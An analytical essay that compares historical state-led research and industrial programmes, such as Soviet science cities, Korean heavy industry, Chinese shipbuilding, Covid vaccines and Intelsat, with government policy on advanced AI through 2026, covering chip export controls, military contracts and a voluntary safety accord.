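During the Cold War, the Soviet government spent about two-thirds of its research money on military work and concentrated much of that work in special towns. *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) identifies 95 of these *science cities* in what is now Russia. Most date from after the Second World War, and each specialised in a field such as nuclear physics, aerospace or chemistry. They are probably the closest historical equivalent to an enclave for AI research.

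The Soviet authorities sealed off the cities where people worked on nuclear weapons, missiles, aircraft or electronics. Visitors needed a permit and had to pass checkpoints, new residents needed clearance from the KGB, and foreigners could not enter. Residents had to keep their address secret, and some of the cities appeared only on classified maps. To attract scientists, the government offered them better flats, better-stocked shops and more cultural life than other Soviet citizens had. Since the 1930s, it had also taken scientists and engineers from the labour camps to work in prison laboratories. These prisoners made some important breakthroughs despite poor incentives.

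A few trusted officials chose the cities' sites in secret, usually without expert advice. They put some near Moscow, where ministries could supervise them, and others in forests or deep in the Urals and Siberia, beyond the range of enemy bombers. Although the state had a monopoly on weapons work, it duplicated the Sarov weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, so that one would survive if an enemy destroyed the other, and so that the two would compete.

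Choosing sites this way was bad planning, but it helps researchers. NASA chose contractors that might have grown anyway, whereas Soviet planners apparently paid little attention to a town's commercial prospects. Schweiger and colleagues therefore matched each science city with an ordinary town that had been similar in population, growth rate, location, nearby industry and other respects. They matched closed cities only with towns under similar restrictions, such as those with military bases.

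To find the best match, they divided each difference between two towns by how much towns usually vary on that characteristic, which made kilometres and numbers of people comparable. (They also corrected for overlap between characteristics and gave some more weight than others.) Suppose a science city has 50,000 people and is 10 km from a railway. One candidate has 60,000 people and is also 10 km from a railway, while another has 50,000 people but is 40 km away. If towns typically vary by 20,000 people and 30 km, the first candidate is the better match because it differs by half a unit and the second differs by a whole unit.

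Soviet support then ended abruptly. Russian research spending fell from about 2% of GDP in 1990 to 0.74% in 1992, while the economy was shrinking, and about half the country's research jobs disappeared. Twenty years later, the science cities still had more graduates, more research and computing jobs, and more patents than the matched towns. In a summary for CEPR, a European network of economists, the researchers estimated the difference in monthly pay at roughly $250 for high-skilled jobs and $100–120 for low-skilled ones.

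Fourteen of the cities have received direct government support again since the early 2000s. Excluding them reduces the estimated effect on patents by about 65%, but most of the other differences remain. Current government support seems to matter a great deal for invention and much less for education and pay. *Innovation in Russia*, a separate study, finds that the presence of Soviet science cities in a region still strongly predicts patenting.

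Schweiger and colleagues attribute the lasting effects mostly to skilled people who could not or would not move away, and who attracted or helped other skilled people. Science cities receive no more government money than similar towns, and perhaps less, so town budgets do not explain the difference. Firms near a science city also perform better, though this is a correlation and holds only within a short distance.

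None of this shows that the country gained, because the government had taken the scientists from other places, where they would also have taught, invented things and spent their wages. The CEPR summary tentatively estimates that recreating this distribution of workers would require a subsidy of about 150% of the local wage for each high-skilled worker, or 1,500 a month for someone who would otherwise earn 1,000. The study also compares closed cities with other closed towns, so it does not measure the effect of closing a city.

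### South Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea also built up its industry for military reasons, but it sold the products abroad. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to take on more of their own defence. South Korea had no arms industry, and North Korea's military was as strong as its own. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) studies the government's response, a drive from 1973 to 1979 to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had refused to finance earlier projects of this kind, and in 1969 the World Bank concluded that the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

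The government's main tool was cheap credit. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending, at interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below the benchmark. Firms in the targeted industries also got tax breaks and could import machinery and materials with little or no duty.

Lane uses much the same method as Gross and Sampat did for wartime research, comparing targeted manufacturing industries with others between 1967 and 1986. Lane measures how far the two groups had diverged since 1972, just before the drive. If a targeted industry's output rose from 100 to 300 while another's rose from 100 to 150, the targeted industry's output would have doubled relative to the other's.

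Targeted industries more than doubled their output relative to the rest, and their output per worker rose over 15% more. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. Much of the export success came after 1979, when the government withdrew most of the support, so an evaluation then would have missed it. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other inputs from the targeted sectors also grew, while the targeted sectors' own suppliers gained little.

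These estimates are good evidence that the drive changed what South Korea made, but weaker evidence that it made the country richer, since Lane leaves out the policy's cost and its effect on the economy as a whole. Part of that cost came from subsidised loans. A loan of 1,000 at 5 percentage points below the benchmark rate saves the borrower 50 a year at someone else's expense. The government required banks and pension funds to put money into a fund for the favoured industries, and savers often earned less than inflation. In August 1972 President Park Chung-hee had also ordered firms' informal debts converted into long-term, low-interest loans, which hurt the many households that had lent the money.

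Those people had little chance to object. Park gave himself nearly unlimited powers in October 1972, and the law severely restricted strikes. Lane thinks this partly explains why the policy was coherent, because neither lobbyists nor voters decided which industries got the loans. Workers shared in the growth, as real wages rose quickly in the late 1970s, but the large family-owned conglomerates (*chaebol*) gained lasting power as well as income. The drive ended because the head of Park's intelligence service shot him in 1979.

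### China's shipbuilding subsidies

Shipbuilding was one of South Korea's targeted industries, and by the early 2000s the country was a world leader in it. China then set out to overtake South Korea. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that between 2006 and 2013 the Chinese government gave its shipbuilders support worth RMB 624 billion, or about $91 billion. The shipbuilders' revenue over the same years was only about RMB 1,360 billion.

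No public record lists these subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them. They estimated what it cost shipyards to build ships, invest and open before and after the policy began, compared China with other countries where they could, and treated the unexplained fall in costs as support. Anything else that lowered Chinese yards' costs at the same time would inflate the subsidy estimate. The researchers then simulated the world shipbuilding industry with and without the support.

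China's shipbuilding subsidies raised its share of the world market by 42%, but only 30% of its extra production added to the number of ships in the world. The rest replaced ships that yards elsewhere, mainly in South Korea and Japan, would have built. In the long run, Chinese shipbuilders' profits rose by only 18 for every 100 of subsidy.

More than two-thirds of China's financial support for shipbuilding helped new yards to open, for example with cheap land. This attracted small, inefficient firms, many of which had nothing to build once demand collapsed after the financial crisis. By the 2011–2015 plan, sixteen provinces had named shipbuilding a priority, so they were duplicating one another's work as well as that of other countries. The government later limited its support to a "White List" of approved yards. Of the 56 listed yards in the data, only 31 were among the 56 most profitable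 according to the model, and the government favoured state-owned firms in its selection.

Foreign customers gained a lot from this. From 2006 to 2013, lower ship prices saved the world's shipowners RMB 290 billion, while Chinese yards' gross profits rose by 153 billion and Korean and Japanese yards' profits fell by 144 billion. Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of orders in the later years. If Chinese owners received a tenth of the savings, foreign owners gained about 261 billion, more than the Chinese yards did. After subtracting the Korean and Japanese yards' losses, the net foreign gain was still 117 billion, largely at the expense of Chinese taxpayers.

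China's government may have wanted something other than profit. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, although they do not estimate how much of that was a net benefit. Military shipbuilding also grew severalfold at state-owned yards that built commercial ships, which suggests that the navy benefited. But Barwick and colleagues find no sign that yards learned from one another, which is one of the usual reasons for subsidising a young industry. Lane does find some evidence of such learning in South Korea, so the results of this kind of policy seem to depend on whether the industry still has much to learn.

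### Covid-19 vaccines

Subsidised shipyards sold ships to whoever paid, but when Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, governments secured doses for their own citizens first.

Public money helped produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. The US government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main candidates and paid for much of the manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. It gave the American company Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and a further $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government promised it $1.95 billion if it delivered 100 million authorised doses.

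Backing six candidates reduced the risk that none would succeed. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, one alone would fail half the time, while all six would fail only 1.6% of the time. When each month of delay means many deaths, that reduction in risk is worth a few wasted factories. Duplication among the Chinese shipyards had no such benefit, because building bulk carriers was already well understood.

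Rich countries signed most of the early contracts for Covid-19 vaccines. Anthony So and Joshua Woo, two public health researchers, found that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for countries with 14% of the world's people. COVAX, a pooled buying scheme set up by the World Health Organization and its partners, was meant to supply poorer countries at the same time as rich ones, but it raised its money later and had to wait for doses. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

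Access to Covid-19 vaccines also depended on where the factories were. The United States used its contracts and wartime production powers to claim most American-made doses until the spring of 2021. The European Union began requiring export permits in January, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, although European factories continued to export on a large scale. India stopped most exports that spring during a severe wave of infections. COVAX, which had relied on an Indian manufacturer, delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for 2021.

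Rival programmes partly filled the gap. Indonesia, Turkey and Brazil all started vaccinating in January 2021 with a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac. It gave less protection in trials than the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, but it was worth more to outsiders like these because they could get it.

Users of Covid-19 vaccines gained far more than the companies that made them. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. They calculated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had vaccinated a fifth of its people by the end of 2021, as COVAX intended.

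Moderna made about $12 billion in profit in 2021 from a vaccine it had developed with US government scientists. It later agreed to pay the US government $400 million to use one of their inventions. Germany owned none of the product but recovered more of its money through tax. Its government had granted BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, up to €375 million, and BioNTech's tax bill on its 2021 profits was nearly €5 billion. AstraZeneca, which made Oxford University's vaccine, promised to sell it at cost during the pandemic. Governments could therefore limit private rents in several ways, and those that settled the terms before they knew the vaccine worked had the stronger position.

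Voters could not easily judge the deals made on their behalf. The European Commission blacked out large parts of its contracts before publishing them, and in 2024 an EU court ruled that it had not given the public enough access to the contracts.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a world network alone, but it chose to share one. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the American telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would have served mainly the busy and profitable routes between rich countries.

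Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to represent the United States. Half of its shares went to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. Outside companies built the satellites under competitive contracts.

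Votes followed expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most long-distance calls, and the formula also counted its domestic calls over 2,000 km, such as those to Hawaii. Forethought puts its starting share at 60.1%. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes in total, which Forethought says would leave the United States with at least 50.5%. (The two figures do not quite fit, since 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would fit.)

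On important questions, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes in addition to its own majority. That meant winning over at least one European country, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them. If members had not agreed after 60 days, an extra 8.5% was enough for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

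Europe accepted these terms because it could not yet build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the country used the satellites, and COMSAT lost management of the system by 1979. The United States had given up later influence in return for speed and control over the first big choices, including the choice of a satellite type that let poorer countries use cheaper ground stations.

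Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to the system's inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms matched others on price and quality. By the 1990s, according to the OECD, Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share every year from its use of the system over the previous 180 days, with a minimum share of 0.05%. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) illustrates such an adjustment with a member that has 3% of the investment but 4% of the use. That member would buy another 1%, and the money would go to members whose shares had shrunk.

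This rule removed most of the harm that a monopoly could do to Intelsat's members. Suppose Intelsat charged its members 100 more than its costs, and one member accounted for 10% of both the use and the capital. That member would pay 10 too much and then receive 10 back as an owner. No member could get rich by overcharging the others, whatever the price. According to a White House paper, Intelsat earned a good cumulative return of 15.9% between 1973 and 1991, but each country's representative, usually its telephone company, could charge its own customers whatever it liked, so the rule did not guarantee cheap calls.

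Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, five years after its founding. By COMSAT's count, five countries had access to the first satellite in 1965, and about 120 countries and territories had access to the system by the company's fifteenth year. The yearly cost of capacity in orbit fell to little more than a hundredth of its 1965 level, according to *INTELSAT*, an essay that defends the organisation. Better technology would have caused much of that fall under any owner.

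National rivalry continued even though countries shared satellites through Intelsat. The Soviet Union set up its own, much smaller network in 1971. The United States agreed to launch a French and German satellite in 1974 but would not let them use it commercially, which strengthened Europe's determination to build its own rocket, Ariane. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took Intelsat's best customers and forced it to cut prices. Because Intelsat had to charge everyone the same, poor countries also got the lower prices, while rich countries lost interest in keeping it going. Its members privatised it in 2001.

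### What outsiders got, and why

| Case | Duplication | Speed | Access for outsiders | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet science cities | Deliberate for some weapons work | Fast in weapons; civilian benefits unclear | None while the cities were closed | Party, army and secret police |
| South Korea's drive | Repeated what Japan and others had done | Six years of support, with much export success afterwards | Foreigners could buy the products | An autocrat |
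| Chinese shipbuilding | High, both abroad and between provinces | Met its output targets years early | Foreign shipowners received most of the price savings | Central and provincial governments |
| Covid-19 vaccines | High, but useful as insurance | Under a year to the first fully tested vaccine | Late for poor countries, earlier with Chinese vaccines | Mostly elected governments, through partly secret contracts |
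| Intelsat | Low at first | Five years to global coverage | Open to most countries, with little say for small users | Member states, with the United States in the lead until 1973 |

Outsiders gained most from programmes that needed something from them. South Korea and China needed export customers to keep their factories busy. Intelsat needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and the United States wanted their goodwill. The science cities needed only secrets from foreigners. Generosity mattered less, since most vaccine-producing countries had promised to share fairly but still supplied themselves first.

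On this evidence, a country that hopes for access to someone else's AI should make itself hard to replace. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as the main model for a pooled AI project. Forethought observes that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. That would give those allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, but most countries supply nothing comparable.

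A programme's speed is a poor guide to who gained from it, because the fast programmes include both the most open and the most closed. Pooling didn't slow programmes down much either. Setting up Intelsat took two years, and the satellites followed within months. But the United States already had the technology and negotiated with a few friendly governments, so a pool that included its main rival would probably have taken much longer to set up.

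### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anyone can copy model weights at almost no cost, whereas a ship or a vaccine dose can serve only one buyer. If vaccines could have been copied as easily, India's export ban would have mattered much less. But a copy of the weights is useful only to someone with enough compute to run it. If a country needs 10,000 chips to meet demand for a model and has 1,000, it can meet only a tenth of that demand, even if the weights are free. Compute is like vaccine factories, which governments used first for their own people. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic, but that promise alone produced no doses for countries without the factories and know-how.

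Because model weights are cheap to copy, a second AI programme could skip much of the training cost if the first one published its weights or spies stole them. A second shipyard, by contrast, needs its own steel for each ship. Duplication in AI is therefore partly a result of secrecy, and a government could avoid some of it by sharing its weights. Chips can't be shared this way, so two countries that both want to serve many users will still need two large sets of data centres.

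Intelsat's voting rule would also be harder to apply to AI. Telephone calls were harmless and easy to count, and armed forces ran their own satellites for secret traffic, whereas an hour of compute might be used to design a drug or a weapon. Forethought accepts that military uses would make a shared AI project more difficult and suggests limiting full access to a few close allies, which would make the project much less open than Intelsat was.

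The science cities kept some of their value after their funding ended because educated people stayed there. A closed site where AI systems did most of the research would leave behind few such people, along with buildings, a power connection and chips that lose most of their value within a few years. So the lasting local gains that Schweiger and colleagues found are a poor argument for hosting an AI enclave, unless it employs and trains many people.

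The scientists and workers these programmes relied on were also a check on the state, though often a weak one. Soviet leaders could move scientists to a secret town, but they still offered them better flats and shops as an incentive. South Korea's drive to industrialise created a large workforce whose demands the government later had to deal with. In the summer of 1987, weeks after mass protests had forced the government to accept free presidential elections, workers at the shipyards and car plants of Ulsan went on strike in huge numbers and won higher pay and independent unions. AI programmes still depend on researchers, chip engineers and electricians who can refuse to work. A government whose AI systems could do those jobs would have much less reason to listen to these workers.

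## What governments are doing now

Up to December 2026, governments mostly left companies to build advanced AI and tried to influence them from outside. They paid for compute, set terms for military contracts, decided who could buy chips and asked to see new models early. No government has yet built advanced AI the way the United States built the atomic bomb or South Korea built its steel industry. Many of the programmes governments announced are still plans, so announcements are a poor guide to what anyone can use.

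### The American Manhattan Project that never started

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI, listing it first among its proposals. Under the plan, Congress would have let officials sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would have given AI projects priority for scarce supplies. The companies would have stayed private, as NASA's contractors did. The commission offered little evidence that China was racing for AGI, and Congress never set up the programme.

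The need for public money is now a weak argument for a state-led AI programme. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's prices. Chatham House, a British think tank, puts large American cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion for 2025 alone. A state programme would have to offer something these companies cannot easily buy, such as military protection, classified data or faster permission to build power lines.

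The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the closest the United States has to a central AI programme. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the aim is to use AI for science, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy directs the mission and is to connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories and double the productivity of American research within ten years. By the end of 2025, the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

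The order includes no funding, so the mission depends on what Congress provides. It also leaves ownership of inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments, to later rules. During the Second World War, several companies refused to sign research contracts until officials had settled who would own inventions. Until the Energy Department settles this, nobody can say whether taxpayers, laboratories or partner companies will collect the income from a new drug or battery.

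### Military contracts and the power to refuse

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The terms mattered more than the sums, which were modest for companies of that size. In a dispute early in 2026, Anthropic supported lawful national-security work except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon would not let a supplier rule out lawful uses.

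In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. According to The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was still reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model by June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

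The dispute exposes a weakness in the case for having several developers. Suppose each of four companies has a 70% chance of refusing an abusive demand, independently of the others. All four would refuse only 24% of the time, so the government would have a 76% chance of finding a willing supplier, compared with 30% if there were only one company. In the earlier example, having four developers raised the chance that someone would expose a hidden loyalty by the same amount. Competition did have one benefit in the Anthropic case, since the public learned what the Pentagon wanted. Inside a single project, the disagreement might have stayed private.

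### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary accord of September 2026 has four layers. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and checks that they do not break into other systems. An internal team tests whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor tests it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and a co-founder of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is simply the name that Trump has ordered the government to use for AI.)

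The accord has no common auditor and no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Most of the oversight arrangements did not exist when the companies signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They said they would "aim" for a first board review by the same date. Under the accord, nobody outside the companies has the legal power to forbid a training run, which the safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a single project would have. None of the accord's four layers deals with prices, access or profits.

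A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing for new models but set up a voluntary process for the government to test a model for 30 days before release. Officials have more informal influence than the order suggests. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access anyway.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth among its members. The group has 120 days to report to the president on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the danger of too much regulation. It is also considering whether the law should require AI labs to report hacking and security breaches. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence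 director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies.

So far the Force advises more than it directs, but Clayton has described giving instructions without any new law to authorize them. He said that after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, officials immediately told the company to help repair the affected systems and prevent a repeat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes him telling developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

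That request was reasonable, and a company would be foolish to refuse it, but an unreasonable one could come through the same channel. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorised the Force. Most of its members work for the president and its report goes to him, so this is close to the arrangement Forethought worried about, in which AI developers and the executive branch become closely tied. But the companies are still separate from the government and can complain in public.

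### Private firms that hold back their best models

Private companies have already kept their best models partly for insiders, as some feared a state project would. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after concluding that it was the company's first model to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first.

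Staff see a model first, then officials and vetted partners, then everyone else, who may get a weaker version. This is much the order one would expect from a secretive government. But these companies told the public what they had built and why they were limiting it, and they wanted customers for the rest. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms Race" scenario, by contrast, the government and its partner companies denied that their project existed.

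It matters why a company holds a model back. A company worried about hacking should withhold only the dangerous functions and release them once defenders have had time to repair their software. If it wants to protect its lead, it should keep the whole model for its own research, including the ability to summarise contracts or write spreadsheets. Astra fits the first pattern better. Mythos is harder to classify, because Anthropic initially withheld all of it and only later offered Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. A chip shortage could also lead a company to limit its customers, which would look much the same from outside.

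Restricted access also disadvantages those left out. A software company that can search its code with Mythos can sell a safer product than a competitor that cannot. Everyone who uses the repaired software is safer too. But a hospital gets no benefit if no partner has examined its own old system, and it may face attackers with better tools. Companies decide who gets access, rather than a state programme, but for the hospital this makes little difference to that decision.

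### Rationing chips abroad

The US government controls access to chips more formally than access to models. Until November 2026, its export rules dealt mainly with shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China.

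A rule that took effect on 19 November limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with an estimated 100,000 chips running at Stargate in Texas. Officials add together the performance of sites that share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent small, unconnected batches of chips to serve customers, but could not easily train a frontier model on them.

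The rule leaves much of the policing to suppliers. If a foreign data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre that later starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

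The rule also affects who earns the income from AI in countries that have no dispute with the United States. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter files a report. If a local firm and an American cloud company owned identical data centres in Malaysia, the American company could order its chips while the local firm waited for a licence. If the local firm lost customers because of the delay, profit that might have stayed in Malaysia would go to shareholders in the United States. The need to stop smuggling may justify this, but nationalist development would have the same effect.

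The same rule cancels most of a January 2025 regulation, including its special export category for model weights. The Trump administration had already refused to enforce that regulation. Washington dropped this general rule on weights only months after it used an individual order to cut foreigners off from two models. A general rule would at least let foreign customers know in advance when they might lose access.

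China wants to prevent further controls. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures days before the rule took effect, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day it took effect, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. Washington still allows limited shipments of Nvidia's older H200 chip under licence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt the friendlier relationship will survive the new curbs.

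The two governments have also discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that officials relied on calling one another directly. A few days before the summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to act together against theft and smuggling and to protect ports, power and networks. The declaration gives members these duties but does not guarantee them a supply of chips or models.

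### China funds AI and gives much of it away

China's government puts a lot of public money into AI, though the headline figures mix money spent with money it hopes to raise. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. A fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. A newer venture fund is meant to attract about a trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. None of these funds puts the government in charge of building a particular frontier model.

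Chinese officials steer what companies buy and where they work. The current five-year plan calls for public purchasing and leasing of compute, which gives the state influence over anyone who needs it. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Chinese developers lose some performance so that domestic chipmakers gain customers, much as South Korean savers once paid for steelworks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast the Chinese chips improve.

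The Chinese government also limits the movement of people and companies. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly restricted its staff's travel. After the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, Beijing reviewed the deal and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo it. Entrepreneurs who cannot sell to foreign buyers will probably get lower prices for their companies, so they bear part of the cost of keeping technology in China.

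Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. Zhipu took money from several city governments and still publishes the weights of its models. Anyone abroad with enough compute can use those models without paying the Chinese taxpayers who helped fund them. Foreign shipowners benefited similarly from China's shipyard subsidies.

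Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It noted that the gap between open and closed models was about the same, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed. These estimates are based on test scores, which may overstate the ability of models trained with the tests in mind.

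A secret American programme could deny others more than seven months of progress, because Chinese developers learn partly from models they can see, and some have trained on the answers of American ones. If American companies stopped releasing models, the gap would probably widen. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models, and Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Publishing brings customers and a reputation to a company that is behind, but a company in the lead has less reason to do it because rivals can copy its models. Beijing could also forbid new releases, though it could not recall models already published.

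In China, income from AI goes mainly to the companies and their owners, which include local governments. Access to AI is unusually wide. Political control is harder to judge. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, in contrast with their American counterparts. Because China discloses so little, this is only weak evidence that they are not involved.

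### Are the Gulf's data centres enclaves?

The Gulf states are the best current test of the enclave idea. The most prominent project, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a state-backed AI company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026, which would leave four-fifths of the cluster still to be built.

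The Emirates differ most from the host of a foreign mine in that they own part of the industry. G42 is Emirati, though Microsoft and the American investor Silver Lake hold shares. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has also bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If those companies make large profits in California, some of the money will return to Abu Dhabi, though how much is unclear. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing in October did not disclose the Gulf investors' stakes because none reaches the 5% disclosure threshold.

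Control over the chips is much weaker. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. In July 2026 Washington loosened its rules to let approved companies, including G42, its cloud division Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, import AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The change also covers technology for oil and gas production (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' help in the war with Iran.

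G42 and Core42 will lose the privilege on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win new approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that the clause baffled export lawyers. It is unclear whether registering in an American state would be enough or whether Emirati owners would have to sell a majority stake. The Emirates could end up providing the land and paying for the power while losing control of the company that runs the machines, though analysts think Abu Dhabi is more likely to negotiate than to give in.

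Decisions about named companies also invite suspicion. Under the July rule, officials are to "favorably review" chip applications for MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a business linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The timing does not prove that anyone traded a favour. But the permit in the earlier price example cost 20 and was worth 80 on the open market. When officials grant such permits one by one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reasons are good.

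The Emirates' data centres are unlikely to bring in much income through jobs, but they may bring in more through tax. Since 2025 the Emirates have applied a 15% minimum tax to large multinationals, which would yield about 38 on the foreign profit of 250 in the earlier enclave example. Local use is a strength, since Emiratis are among the world's keenest users of AI. But it also exposes users to attacks on the data centres, a risk missing from the theory. Strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the country in March 2026, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones.

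On balance, the Emirates differ from a typical enclave because the state owns a good part of the business and residents use the product. But the country depends on Washington for access, and therefore for day-to-day control. It is also investing in the United States, where Core42 is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts. That site may be the safest place for an Emirati company to keep American chips.

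### India, Europe and the other middle powers

India subsidises compute instead of building a national model. In March 2024 its government approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) for the five-year IndiaAI Mission. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the state pays part of the rent for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By early 2026 the programme offered about 38,000 chips, which approved users could rent for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip per hour. One of the users, Sarvam, has trained language models for India and published weights.

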